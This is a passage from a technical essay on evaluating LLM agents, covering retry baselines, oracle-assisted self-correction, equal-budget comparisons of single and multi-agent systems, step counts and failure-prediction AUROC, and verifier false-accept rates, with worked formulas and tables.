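n reality the developer would have to measure this mixture by running the old loop several times on each task. If *n* attempts at a task produced *c* passes, the standard estimate of the chance that at least one of *k* attempts would pass (known as pass@k) is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For three passes in ten attempts and *k* = 3, this is 1 − 35/120, or 71%. The average over all tasks is a retry baseline. If the new system beats it, something other than repetition has probably helped, such as the test failures that the model reads before its next edit. Falling short does not prove the opposite, because the baseline assumes perfect selection. A closer comparison would keep the verifier and the limit of three attempts but make the model start afresh each time, without seeing why the last repair failed.

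### Stopping when the answer is right

Some experiments have achieved perfect selection by using the benchmark's answers. In self-correction, a model reviews its own answer and revises it, sometimes over several rounds. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2024) found that gains reported in earlier work depended on using the correct labels to decide when to stop. The model revised only wrong answers, so revision could hardly lower its score. Without the labels, self-correction did not improve reasoning in the models tested and often made it worse.

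Even random guessing raises accuracy under such a rule. Suppose a model gets 60% of five-option questions right and, whenever the label marks its answer as wrong, picks at random from the options it hasn't tried. Its accuracy rises to 70% after one retry (60 + 40 × ¼) and to 100% after four.

Jarmak recommends labelling such experiments "oracle-assisted". A fair retry needs a signal that the system would also have after deployment, such as a failed unit test, a compiler error or a badly formatted output. Of the calendar agent's tests, only the visible ones qualify.

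Retries with a fair signal can be hard to beat. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) re-evaluated published agent systems on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and found that retrying the model could match more elaborate systems at a fraction of the cost. Jarmak cautions that a result on single functions may not carry over to work on whole repositories, but recommends comparing the full system there, too, with one direct model call and with one retry after a defined failure signal.

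Later work mostly supports the doubts about self-correction. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) found that a model that repeatedly refined its own answer scored lower than the same model answering once, despite using more compute. When Dip and colleagues made Qwen3-4B check every answer on CommonsenseQA, accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.3%, because the model changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

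A second call can raise accuracy just by letting the model finish an attempt that was cut off. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, checking every answer raised accuracy from 59.0% to 75.5%. But the first attempt was limited to 4,096 tokens, and 45.4% of attempts reached that limit. Many of the "corrections" only gave the model room to finish. Dip and colleagues therefore added a comparison in which the model had a limit of 8,192 tokens from the start and no second call.

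| Method on MATH500 | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, limit 4,096 | 59.0% | 4,313 |
| Check every answer | 75.5% | 8,125 |
| Check selected answers | 76.3% | 7,104 |
| One attempt, limit 8,192 | 76.0% | 5,124 |

Selective checking gains 17.3 points over the short attempt but only 0.3 over the longer attempt, which is within the noise, and it uses 39% more tokens than the longer attempt. The 17.3 points are therefore mostly a consequence of the original token limit. Results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are consistent with this. Checking every answer raised accuracy from 15.8% to 52.6% on the 38 attempts that the limit had cut off, but lowered it from 95.7% to 94.6% on the 1,281 that had finished. Selective checking may still suit an operator who needs a record of explicit checks.

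### What should an equal budget hold equal?

More time or tokens can change a score as much as a new design can. In a study by He and colleagues, each agent had 50 minutes, and the researchers calculated what share of checkers would have passed with an earlier cut-off. The average was 7.2% at 10 minutes, 26.1% at 30 and 32.3% at 50. These figures describe when successful runs finished, and agents might work differently if they knew they had only 10 minutes. Even so, we could learn very little about two systems' designs from a comparison that gave one 10 minutes and the other 50.

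Systems given the same limits can still take very different numbers of turns. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) describes an earlier comparison that matched the maximum number of iterations and the average reasoning tokens per trial, yet the single agent averaged 7.2 turns and the centrally managed team averaged 27.7. The paper's own protocol counts output tokens from every agent, including hidden reasoning, and caps the team's use during each episode. A separate run also caps the single agent to test whether the cap itself affects the results.

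Jarmak would count all input and output tokens from the moment the task enters the system, including those used by failed calls, discarded attempts, planners and critics. Dollar cost and waiting time need separate figures, since prices change and agents working in parallel can finish sooner with the same number of tokens.

### One agent or several, at the same budget

Multi-agent systems need this kind of comparison more than most because each extra agent adds model calls. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares a single agent with multi-agent teams under a limit on "thinking tokens", the tokens a model spends on intermediate reasoning, excluding prompts and final answers. The tests covered four models and two benchmarks, with questions that required several linked facts. The single agent received the whole budget in one call.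 In the sequential team, a planner split the question into steps, the workers shared the budget, and another call combined their results. In the debate team, two agents answered and criticised each other before a final call chose the answer.

| Thinking-token budget | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
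| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

These are averages over the eight combinations of model and benchmark. At 100 tokens, hardly any reasoning takes place. From 500 tokens upward, the single agent has the highest average, though its lead over debate is under one point at the two largest budgets. Debate is ahead in some individual cases, notably with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the MuSiQue benchmark, where it scores 45.8% at 10,000 tokens and the single agent scores 42.8%.

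The budgets were upper limits, and the single agent often used less. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 1,000-token limit on MuSiQue, the single agent averaged 217 to 286 thinking tokens and the sequential team averaged 483 to 565, depending on which of the two systems got the question right. This makes the single agent's wins more impressive, and it means that teams could have won partly because they used more of the budget.

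Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect the single agent to do well. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* the full context, and *M* the messages that agents write from that context. Since *M* depends only on *C* and chance, it cannot hold more information about *Y* than *C* does:

I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. An ideal single agent could always write the same messages itself and then answer from them, so it can do at least as well as the team.

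The argument gives no guarantee when a model fails to use its context ideally, as real models do. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30% of the context's tokens with random ones, the single agent stayed ahead of the sequential team. At 70%, the team was clearly better. Splitting the work may help a model separate useful information from misleading text. But when they added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, the single agent stayed ahead throughout. The experiments involved only text, so they do not cover teams whose members use different tools.

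### A gap that an equal budget did not settle

Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, studied a more structured task. The systems had to work out how value-added tax applies to 40 invented cross-border sales, and a rule-based program supplied the correct answers. Each system attempted each case five times. A single agent scored 75.5%. A system that divided the same steps between two workers scored 83.0%, but used 14,590 tokens per case, compared with 11,899 for the single agent.

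Santos then gave the single agent a longer prompt with worked examples and a scratchpad, which brought it to 13,230 tokens, within the planned 10% of the team's figure. It scored 76.5%, still 6.5 points behind the team, with a 95% interval from 16.5 points behind to 2.5 points ahead. Santos applied a rule fixed in advance and reports that the larger prompt budget could explain the team's advantage, but notes that the extra tokens raised the single agent's score by only one point.

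The experiment was too small to distinguish between these explanations. The interval implies a standard error of about 4.8 points, so the gap is only 1.3 standard errors. With the same spread, a test would need roughly 175 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 6.5 points.

Testing more cases would not remove a difference in how the systems retry. When a validation check fails, the team can redo one step, such as finding the tax rate, whereas the single agent must redo the whole determination. Both can retry the same number of times, but the team's retries take less work and are better targeted. The same comparison with more cases could therefore establish that the team scores higher without showing that having two workers is the cause.

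In a further experiment, Santos forced a timeout in each case to see how well the systems recovered. A version with one worker, run by the same control software as the team, rose from 72.0% to 88.0%, higher than any system had scored without the timeouts. This is a gain of 16 points (interval 6.5 to 26.5). The timeout came before the worker had completed a reply, so the restart did not just replace a bad answer. But the restarted runs used about 33,100 tokens per case, almost three times as many as without the timeout. The extra work probably contributed to the gain, though the result does not show how. The other systems gained little or nothing from the forced timeouts.

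### A result in favour of several agents

Wunderlich and colleagues compared systems using up to about 20 times the compute of a single answer and found an advantage for multi-agent methods. They tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge across many subjects, and estimated compute from calculation and memory transfer.

| Method | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer | 64.3% |
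| Majority vote over 10 answers | 68.7% |
| Debate, 4 agents | 70.0% |
| Mixture of agents, 5 copies in 4 layers | 71.4% |

In a mixture of agents, several copies of a model propose answers, later layers read the proposals and write improved ones, and a final call combines them. This method scores 7.1 points higher than a single answer, but voting, which involves no collaboration, provides 4.4 of those points. The remaining 2.7 points are a better estimate than the full 7.1 of what the exchange between copies adds.

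That estimate is uncertain. With 1,000 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Each method's score also comes from the best of several settings, chosen on the same questions, which tends to inflate the scores of methods with more settings to try. Voting stopped improving at around ten answers, so a larger budget alone would probably not have closed the gap. In an earlier test, Huang, Chen and colleagues found debate no better than voting with the same number of answers, but they tested only one debate set-up on school mathematics.

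Wunderlich and colleagues' result is compatible with Tran and Kiela's. Tran and Kiela's single agent could spend the whole budget on one longer chain of reasoning, whereas Wunderlich and colleagues compared teams against voting and against a self-refinement method that made answers worse. Whether several agents help at an equal budget may depend largely on how well one agent can use the extra compute.

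### If the system wins, does the reason matter?

A developer could reply that users want the bug fixed and that few of them care whether the fix came from planning, collaboration or a third attempt. For the rest, a gain from retries is real if the signal to retry is still available after deployment and the extra cost is acceptable.

The extra compute is easy to underestimate. In the invented mixture of calendar tasks, the old system makes 1,000 attempts. The new one makes 2,160: 320 on the tasks it always solves, 280 on those it solves half of the time, and 1,560 on those it never solves. At 9,000 tokens per attempt, the additional 1,160 attempts use 10.4 million tokens and produce 60 more repairs, or about 174,000 tokens per additional repair. That may be worthwhile if each repair saves a programmer an afternoon.

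A gain that comes only from extra attempts and compute would not support a claim that the agent plans better or that its members collaborate well. Those claims lead people to expect gains where retries cannot help. An agent that has sent a payment to the wrong account cannot discard the attempt and start again, and an agent writing a legal summary may have no test for deciding whether to try again. The source of the gain also matters to a company deciding what to build. If three attempts by one agent do as well as a team of five, the company does not need to build the team.

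## Do step and retry counts identify failing runs, or only hard tasks?

Step and retry counts are easy to get from a trace, and they seem informative because failed runs tend to be longer. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared three coding agents on two versions of SWE-bench. Failed runs were longer on average in every comparison, by 12.6% to 82.5%. The gap was largest for OpenHands on SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task version, where successful runs averaged 54 steps and failed runs 99. In *ReCast* (2026), a newer dataset of 2,540 agent traces, successful runs averaged 17.2 steps and failed runs 25.9.

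Majgaonkar and colleagues suggest that stopping runs early could save computation on attempts that would fail anyway. But a high step count may only mean that the task is hard, not that the run is going wrong. If so, a step limit would also stop the agent on hard tasks that it was about to solve.

### The pattern reverses on the same task

Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, tested this with 9,374 traces from 19 agents built from eight scaffolds and 14 language models. Each agent attempted all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks once, with minor gaps.

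All 19 agents had longer failed runs than successful ones, by 14.0% to 111.9%. The reverse was true when runs were compared on the same task. Across the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6. Successful runs were longer on 263 of these tasks (63%).

The first comparison keeps the agent the same but mixes easy and hard tasks. Every agent took more steps on the tasks that fewer agents solved, so its failures came disproportionately from tasks where runs are long whether or not the agent succeeds. The second comparison keeps the task the same but mixes agents, and the more capable agents may simply take more steps.

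Both patterns can appear even if the step count doesn't indicate whether a particular run is failing. Suppose a careful agent and a hasty agent each attempt 100 easy and 100 hard tasks, and each agent's step count depends only on the task's difficulty, not on whether the agent succeeds.

| Agent | Steps, easy task | Steps, hard task | Easy tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | Average steps, successes | Average steps, failures |
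|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 30 | 60 | 90 | 50 | 40.7 | 55.0 |
| Hasty | 20 | 40 | 70 | 10 | 22.5 | 35.0 |

Each agent's failed runs are longer than its successful ones because most of its failures are on hard tasks. When only one of the two agents solves a task, it is usually the careful one. So if the two agents' results are independent, the successful runs on these tasks average about 46 steps and the failed runs about 34.

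Step counts are also hard to compare between agents because agents pack different amounts of work into a step. In *DeployBench* (2026), where agents install and run research software, Grok-4.20 issued an average of only 10.4 commands per task, but these contained 115.3 separate operations chained together.

### Repeated runs by the same model

Holding both the model and the task fixed requires running the same model on the same task several times. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this with eight models, running each four times on every SWE-bench Verified task in OpenHands. Tasks that used more tokens had lower accuracy, as in the earlier studies. Within a task, however, accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then stopped improving. The most expensive run used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest and involved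 more repeated viewing and editing of the same files.

The evidence on retries also depends on which runs are compared. Failed runs in DeployBench spent more time than successful ones repeating installation and build steps. On *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a benchmark of long tasks in everyday and professional software, most models succeeded less often when they made more tool-call errors. Both results combine runs from different tasks, and hard tasks may cause more errors. But *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), which also combines tasks, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 made similar numbers of tool calls, with similar error rates, on the business-software tasks it passed and those it failed.

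In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) reanalysed Tool Decathlon traces in which 22 models had attempted each task three times. In 515 of 2,286 model-task pairs, the model both succeeded and failed at least once. Agents retried the same failed tool after about 47% of errors in both successful and failed runs. The retry rate therefore did not distinguish failing runs from successful ones, although a run with more errors would still contain more retries.

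Lee did find that successful and failed runs differed in which tools they used. For each task, Lee listed the tools used in more than half of the successful runs, excluding runs by models from the same family as the one being scored. A run's score was the number of tools it shared with this list divided by the total number of distinct tools in the run and the list combined. Successful runs scored on average 0.060 higher than failed runs of the same model on the same task, or 0.053 higher after adjusting for length. Lee detected no gap in the first half of the run.

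Lee interprets this as runs drifting away from the usual solution and failing as a result. The gap appears late, which also fits the opposite explanation, that runs that have already gone wrong need unusual tools to recover. Lee acknowledges that some unobserved difference between runs could cause both the tool choice and the outcome.

### Reading before editing

Two runs of nearly the same length can proceed very differently. In one example from Mehtiyev and Assunção, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4 took 37 and 36 actions on the same Django bug with the same scaffold. Claude read the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit, ran several checks and passed. GPT-4 found the right file but edited it repeatedly, introduced 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests.

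Across the 19 agents, success correlated more strongly with the order and type of actions than with run length. The figures below are rank correlations (from −1 to +1) with the share of tasks each agent solved.

| Behaviour | Correlation with success |
|---|---|
| Waiting longer before the first edit | +0.68 |
| Spending more of the first ten steps on edits | −0.78 |
| Spending more of the run on validation, such as running tests | +0.50 |

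These correlations are across 19 agents rather than thousands of independent runs, and the agents differ in much more than their habits. Claude 3 Opus started editing immediately on every task and solved 15.1% of them, while an agent with Claude Opus 4.5 waited until about the ninth step to edit and solved more than 78%. The newer model may also be better at repairing code, in which case making the older one read first might not help. In the same dataset, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of scaffold. One agent, Trae with Doubao, solved 78.5% of the tasks while spending only 0.1% of its steps on validation.

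Mehtiyev and Assunção propose a monitor that flags runs with premature edits in the first ten steps. But they also found that agents kept much the same habits whatever the size of the repair, so the monitor would flag nearly every run of an agent that tends to edit prematurely, including runs that would pass.

### How can a predictor score 0.900 without seeing the run?

A failure predictor is a program that estimates, often during a run, how likely the run is to fail. Researchers usually report its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the predictor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk than a randomly chosen successful one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1.

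A pooled AUROC compares failing runs with successful runs from across the benchmark, so the two runs in a pair usually come from different tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters with two Django repair tasks. The same agent attempts each task ten times and solves the easy one nine times and the hard one once. A predictor that ignores the individual run and uses only the task's failure rate gives every attempt at the easy task a risk of 0.1 and every attempt at the hard task a risk of 0.9.

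There are ten failures and ten successes, which make 100 pairs.

| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Points for the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81 |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |
| Either task | The same task | 9 + 9 = 18 | 9 (all ties) |
| Total | | 100 | 90 |

The pooled AUROC is 90/100 = 0.900. Within either task it is exactly 0.500, because all ten attempts have the same risk.

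In general, if *w* is the share of pairs that come from the same task, then

A(pooled) = *w* × A(same task) + (1 − *w*) × A(different tasks).

In the example, *w* is 0.18 and the predictor scores 81/82 = 0.988 on pairs from different tasks, so the sum is 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.900.

The same-task share becomes tiny in a larger benchmark. With 500 tasks, half like the easy one and half like the hard one, only 4,500 of 6.25 million pairs (0.07%) come from the same task. The blind predictor would still score 0.900. If it also separated the failing and successful runs within each task perfectly, and nothing else changed, its pooled AUROC would rise by less than 0.0004. With only one run per task, the pooled figure contains no same-task comparisons, so *w* is zero.

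Real datasets are similar. In those that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined, more than 99.93% of pairs consisted of runs from different combinations of model and task. On 80,036 coding traces, a predictor that used only the model's failure rate in its other runs of the same task reached a pooled AUROC of 0.945. Published AUROCs for predictors that use the traces themselves range from 0.85 to 0.94.

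Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, found the same issue in models that reason without tools. Bulut reconstructed a published method that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether its answer will be correct. After only four tokens of reasoning, the method scored 0.849 across different problems but 0.496 among attempts at the same problem.

### The signal appears late, and mostly in weaker models

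Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested several early monitors on repeated runs and found within-task scores of about 0.50 to 0.55. One released system, EarlyEval, had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent had acted, so it could only have been detecting hard tasks. After one step, its within-task score was between 0.49 and 0.52. A predictor that used only the length of the run so far scored 0.502 to 0.503 within a task.

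More information appears as the run continues. Among 63,657 coding runs that reached at least ten turns, the within-task score rose from 0.509 after the first turn to 0.598 after the tenth. Both scores use the same runs, so the rise can't come from short runs dropping out. Among the runs that reached 20 turns, the score was 0.653.

Those traces came from Llama 3 models. With the stronger Qwen3-Coder-480B, the score stayed near chance through 20 turns. In a third dataset with 17 models, failures were also easier to predict for weaker models. The score was 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. This may be because weak models get visibly stuck, while strong models more often submit plausible but wrong repairs. The models differ in other ways too, so capability may not be the cause.

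Some studies overstate early detection by measuring it after a fraction of the run, such as the first 25%. A live monitor can't do this because it can't know how long an unfinished run will be. One predictor, Automata, scored 0.630 at the 25% point but 0.566 at a fixed turn with a similar amount of trace. The run's final length, which can be calculated from the length of the first 25%, scored 0.614 by itself.

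The same difficulty affects Lee's proposal to check runs when they are 75% complete and restart those with unusual tool choices. Lee estimates that this would raise the success rate of the restarted runs by 8.8 percentage points, but the estimate is a projection from existing traces. A live system would need another way to decide when to check.

### When does stopping a run pay?

A false alarm stops a run that would have succeeded, and the tokens saved by stopping runs help only if the system can use them better elsewhere. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues simulated this tradeoff by drawing recorded runs under fixed token budgets. Their strongest practical alternative to stopping runs was to start with tasks that looked easy and likely to use few tokens, judging ease partly by another model's results. When they added an early monitor to this method, the average number of tasks solved out of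 250 fell by 0.6 to 4.2, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

They then simulated monitors of known quality to find how good one would have to be. Stopping runs after five turns began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, and about 0.93 with 5 million. In another dataset, even a perfect monitor helped only at a budget of 25 million tokens, and not at 2 to 10 million. The thresholds therefore depend heavily on the tasks and the budget. The simulation also gave every method the average number of tokens each task used, which a developer would not know for new tasks.

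A monitor can do better if it waits longer before raising an alarm. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to predict failure, partly on pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task at similar stages. The monitor raises no alarm in the first 20 steps. When set to stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, it saved between 14.6% and 20.4% of tokens across four models.

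The largest saving was with Qwen3.6-27B, where a rule based only on step count saved 11.4%. The monitor therefore detects something besides length. Part of what it detects is probably the task, because a version without access to the recent steps still caught 22.8% of failures. The full monitor caught 30.5%, and the step-count rule caught 19.8%.

With Qwen3.6-27B, the monitor stopped 13.4% of runs, and 76.1% of those would have failed anyway. The other 23.9%, or 3.2% of all runs, would have succeeded, so stopping them would lower the pass rate from 66.6% to about 63.4%. Some operators would accept that drop to use a fifth fewer tokens.

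Restarting stopped runs can recover the loss. A fresh start after an alarm left the pass rate 0.2 to 2.6 points above that of the uninterrupted agent, depending on the model and how readily the monitor raised alarms. Giving the new run access to the stopped run's edits raised the gain to between 3.0 and 5.2 points, but used 20.5% to 43.8% more tokens than a single run. Because a restart is another attempt, a system that restarts runs needs the same equal-budget comparison as any other system with retries.

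### How to test a trace statistic

The first requirement is repeated runs of each task, which also make the headline score more reliable. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which analyses 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, found that a score from one run per task could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run the evaluator used.

Only tasks with both a success and a failure allow a within-task comparison. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), a benchmark built from scientific software, 28.0% of the combinations of model and task had both outcomes in the first three valid attempts. If an agent succeeds with probability *q* and makes *r* independent attempts, the chance of seeing both outcomes is

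1 − *q*ʳ − (1 − *q*)ʳ.

If an agent solves a task 10% of the time, the chance of seeing both a success and a failure is 27% with three attempts and 65% with ten. Comparing successful and failed runs of the same task excludes tasks that the agent always solves or never solves, so the results apply only to the tasks in between.

Kirgis and colleagues recommend starting with prevalence by outcome, which is how often a feature occurs in failed runs and how often in successful ones. The next step is a risk ratio, such as the failure rate of runs with the feature divided by the failure rate of runs without it. Both measures can mislead if the analyst ignores the task. Suppose the calendar agent's developer makes 1,000 runs, half on easy tasks and half on hard ones, and calls any run of more than 40 steps "long".

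| Tasks | Long runs that failed | Short runs that failed | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 of 100 (10%) | 40 of 400 (10%) | 1.0 |
| Hard | 240 of 400 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 1.0 |
| All | 250 of 500 (50%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 2.5 |

Long runs make up 71% of the failures (250 of 350) but only 38% of the successes (250 of 650). Overall, a long run is 2.5 times as likely to fail as a short one, but among tasks of the same difficulty, long and short runs fail at the same rate.

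Real tasks do not come in two neat groups, so with enough data Kirgis and colleagues recommend a mixed-effects regression or a hierarchical Bayesian model. A simple mixed-effects version is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × *x* + *u*(task) + *v*(model),

where *p* is the probability that a run fails, and *u* and *v* let each task and each model have its own baseline failure rate. To keep differences between tasks out of *b*, the analyst can define *x* as the run's step count minus the average for the same model on the same task. A positive *b* then means that a model's longer runs fail more often than its shorter runs on the same task.

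The estimate also needs a confidence interval. Ten runs of one task share the same difficulty, so they are not ten independent pieces of evidence. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues therefore calculate their intervals by resampling whole model-task combinations rather than individual runs. For predictors, they recommend reporting the within-task AUROC and the share of same-task pairs alongside the pooled figure.

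Kirgis and colleagues warn against making causal claims, even after these adjustments, without an experiment or something close to one. If the calendar agent edits the wrong function at the start, that mistake can both lengthen the run and cause it to fail. Longer runs of the same task would then fail more often, but lowering the step limit would only make the agent fail sooner.

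## What happens when the system's own verifier is wrong?

The calendar agent's scaffold acts on every verifier verdict, so a wrong verdict can make it accept a bad repair or discard a good one. An analyst can measure how often each error happens by cross-tabulating the verifier's verdicts with the grader's.

| | Grader passes the work | Grader fails the work |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | The work is probably correct, unless both checks have the same gap | False accept: the verifier missed a fault |
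| Verifier rejects | False reject: the verifier objected to correct work, and any retry was unnecessary | The work is probably wrong, and a retry was justified |

These labels are correct only if the grader is right, and it was wrong about the repair in run F that returned 366.0. Of the six calendar runs, A and B belong in the top left cell, and D and F in the top right. The bottom row is empty because the scaffold never submits rejected repairs, so they are never graded. The second attempt in run B timed out and might belong in that row as a false reject, since it may have been correct but slow. To fill the bottom row, the developer would have to save every rejected repair and grade it after the run.

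### TeamBench: half of the failing work got through

*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports all four cells. It divides each task among three agents. A planner reads the full requirements, an executor edits and runs the code with only a short brief, and a verifier compares the result with the requirements. Operating-system permissions enforce this division, so the verifier can read the code and the executor's test logs but cannot run anything. Kim and colleagues tested all 27 combinations of three models in the three roles, running each combination three times on 25 tasks. Of these 2,025 runs, 1,083 have both a verdict and a grade.

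| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 285 | 384 | 669 |
| Verifier rejects | 20 | 394 | 414 |
| Total | 305 | 778 | 1,083 |

The verifier accepted 384 of 778 failing submissions, a false-accept rate of 49.4%, and rejected 20 of 305 passing submissions, a false-reject rate of 6.6%. A user deciding how far to trust an acceptance needs a different figure, the share of accepted submissions that were correct. This was 285 of 669 (43%, top row), compared with 28% of all submissions. A rejection was much more informative, since 95% of rejected submissions were wrong.

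The 49.4% covers only runs in which the verifier gave a verdict. The other 942 runs have none because of infrastructure errors, timeouts or a verifier that had not yet taken its turn. Kim and colleagues also give a lower false-accept rate of 22.3%, or 384/1,720, which counts all 942 as failing work that the verifier rejected. Nearly all of them do seem to have failed. The pass rates of the 27 combinations imply about 350 passes in all 2,025 runs, and 305 of those were in runs with a verdict, which leaves only about 50. Whether the 942 should count as rejected depends on the scaffold. If it holds work back until a verdict arrives, 22.3% of the failing work gets through. If it submits the work anyway, the figure is (384 + 942)/1,720, or 77.1%.

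The missing verdicts also lower the average false-accept rate, because the verifier with the lowest rate has the most usable verdicts. Each model was the verifier in 675 runs, but GPT-5.4 Mini has 553 usable verdicts, Claude Haiku 4.5 has 331 and Gemini 3 Flash has 199. Their false-accept rates were 36%, 60% and 77%, respectively. Giving the three models equal weight raises the average to 58%.

Faulty grading could explain some of these false accepts, but probably not most of them, because the rate was still 38.7% on tasks that had passed an audit. Human verifiers were lenient too, approving the work in all 11 sessions with human teams, although it met only 60% of the grader's checks on average.

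### How accurate is an accepted answer?

Suppose a system retries until its verifier accepts something. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is correct, *t* the chance that the verifier accepts correct work, and *f* the chance that it accepts wrong work. An attempt is both correct and accepted with probability *pt*, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − *p*)*f*. The system discards everything else, so the accuracy of its accepted answers is

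*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

This formula does not include the number of attempts. More attempts increase the chance that the system accepts an answer, but not the chance that an accepted answer is correct.

TeamBench's pooled rates are *t* = 0.934 and *f* = 0.494. They come from verdicts on finished work rather than repeated attempts, so the figures below illustrate the formula and do not predict TeamBench scores.

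| Accuracy of one attempt (*p*) | Accuracy of accepted answers | Average attempts until acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 1.9 |
| 20% | 32% | 1.7 |
| 40% | 56% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 88% | 1.2 |

The verifier multiplies the odds of a correct answer by *t*/*f*, which is 1.89 here. At *p* = 5%, the odds improve only from 1:19 to about 1:10, or one correct answer for every ten wrong ones.

If *t* = *f*, the verifier accepts correct and incorrect work at the same rate, and the formula reduces to *p*. Retries then use more compute without improving accuracy. With both rates at 0.5, for example, the system makes two attempts on average but is only as accurate as it would be with one.

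For a weak solver, reducing false accepts helps far more than reducing false rejects. If only 5% of the solver's answers are correct (*p* = 5%), a verifier that never rejected correct work would raise the accuracy of accepted answers only from 9.1% to 9.6%. Lowering the false-accept rate *f* from 0.494 to 0.05 would raise that accuracy to 50%, though the system would then need about 11 attempts per acceptance.

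Most systems limit the number of attempts. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the success rate for *n* attempts, counting a task as failed if the verifier accepts nothing:

*pt*/*s* × (1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ), where *s* = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

With *p* = 40%, the TeamBench rates and three attempts, this gives 54%, whereas perfect selection would give 78%. With one attempt, it gives *pt*, or 37%, which is worse than the 40% from submitting every answer unchecked. Iyengar found such a loss on SWE-bench Verified, using an LLM to estimate whether each repair was correct. When the agent had only one attempt, discarding repairs that scored below 0.5 cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter rejected about 23% of the correct repairs and the agent could not try again.

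### Shared blind spots

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that *p*, *t* and *f* stay the same from one attempt to the next. It applies to one task at a time and, like the formula for repeated attempts, gives too high a figure when *p* is a benchmark's average. In the earlier mixture, the chance of success is 90% on half of the tasks and 10% on the rest. With the TeamBench rates, accepted answers are correct 94% of the time on the easy tasks and 17% on the hard ones, or 56% on average. Using the average success rate, *p* = 50%, in the formula gives 65%.

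In the same example, 65% of the answers accepted on the first attempt are correct, but only 24% of those accepted on the third. Most easy tasks have finished by then, so late acceptances come mainly from hard tasks. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found that in mathematical reasoning, too, the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose with the number of attempts needed. An analyst can check for this pattern in any system with retries by grading the accepted answers and calculating accuracy for each attempt number.

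Blind spots that the solver and verifier share, such as the leap-year mistake in run D, are harder to detect. Any repair with that mistake passes the visible tests, so *f* is 1 for it. The scaffold stops at the first such repair and skips the remaining attempts.

A second verifier helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight LLM judges on answers to the MATH-500 problems. A third of the wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges. A single judge, picked at random, accepted 93.1% of correct answers and 50.7% of wrong ones, almost the same rates as the TeamBench verifiers. A majority vote over nine such calls raised both figures, to 95.5% and 53.4%. Their ratio, *t*/*f*, fell slightly from 1.84 to 1.79, and the system's success rate barely changed.

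On the science questions of GPQA, the judges' mistakes overlapped less. Nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and added 4.8 points to the success rate when the system had 64 candidate answers. A forecast based on the judges' average error rates put the gain at 10.0 points, which was too high because those rates varied with the difficulty of the question. In a simulation in *VStress* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the advantage of five verdicts over one shrank from 11 points to zero as the verifiers' errors became fully shared.

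### Can a weak model retry its way past a strong one?

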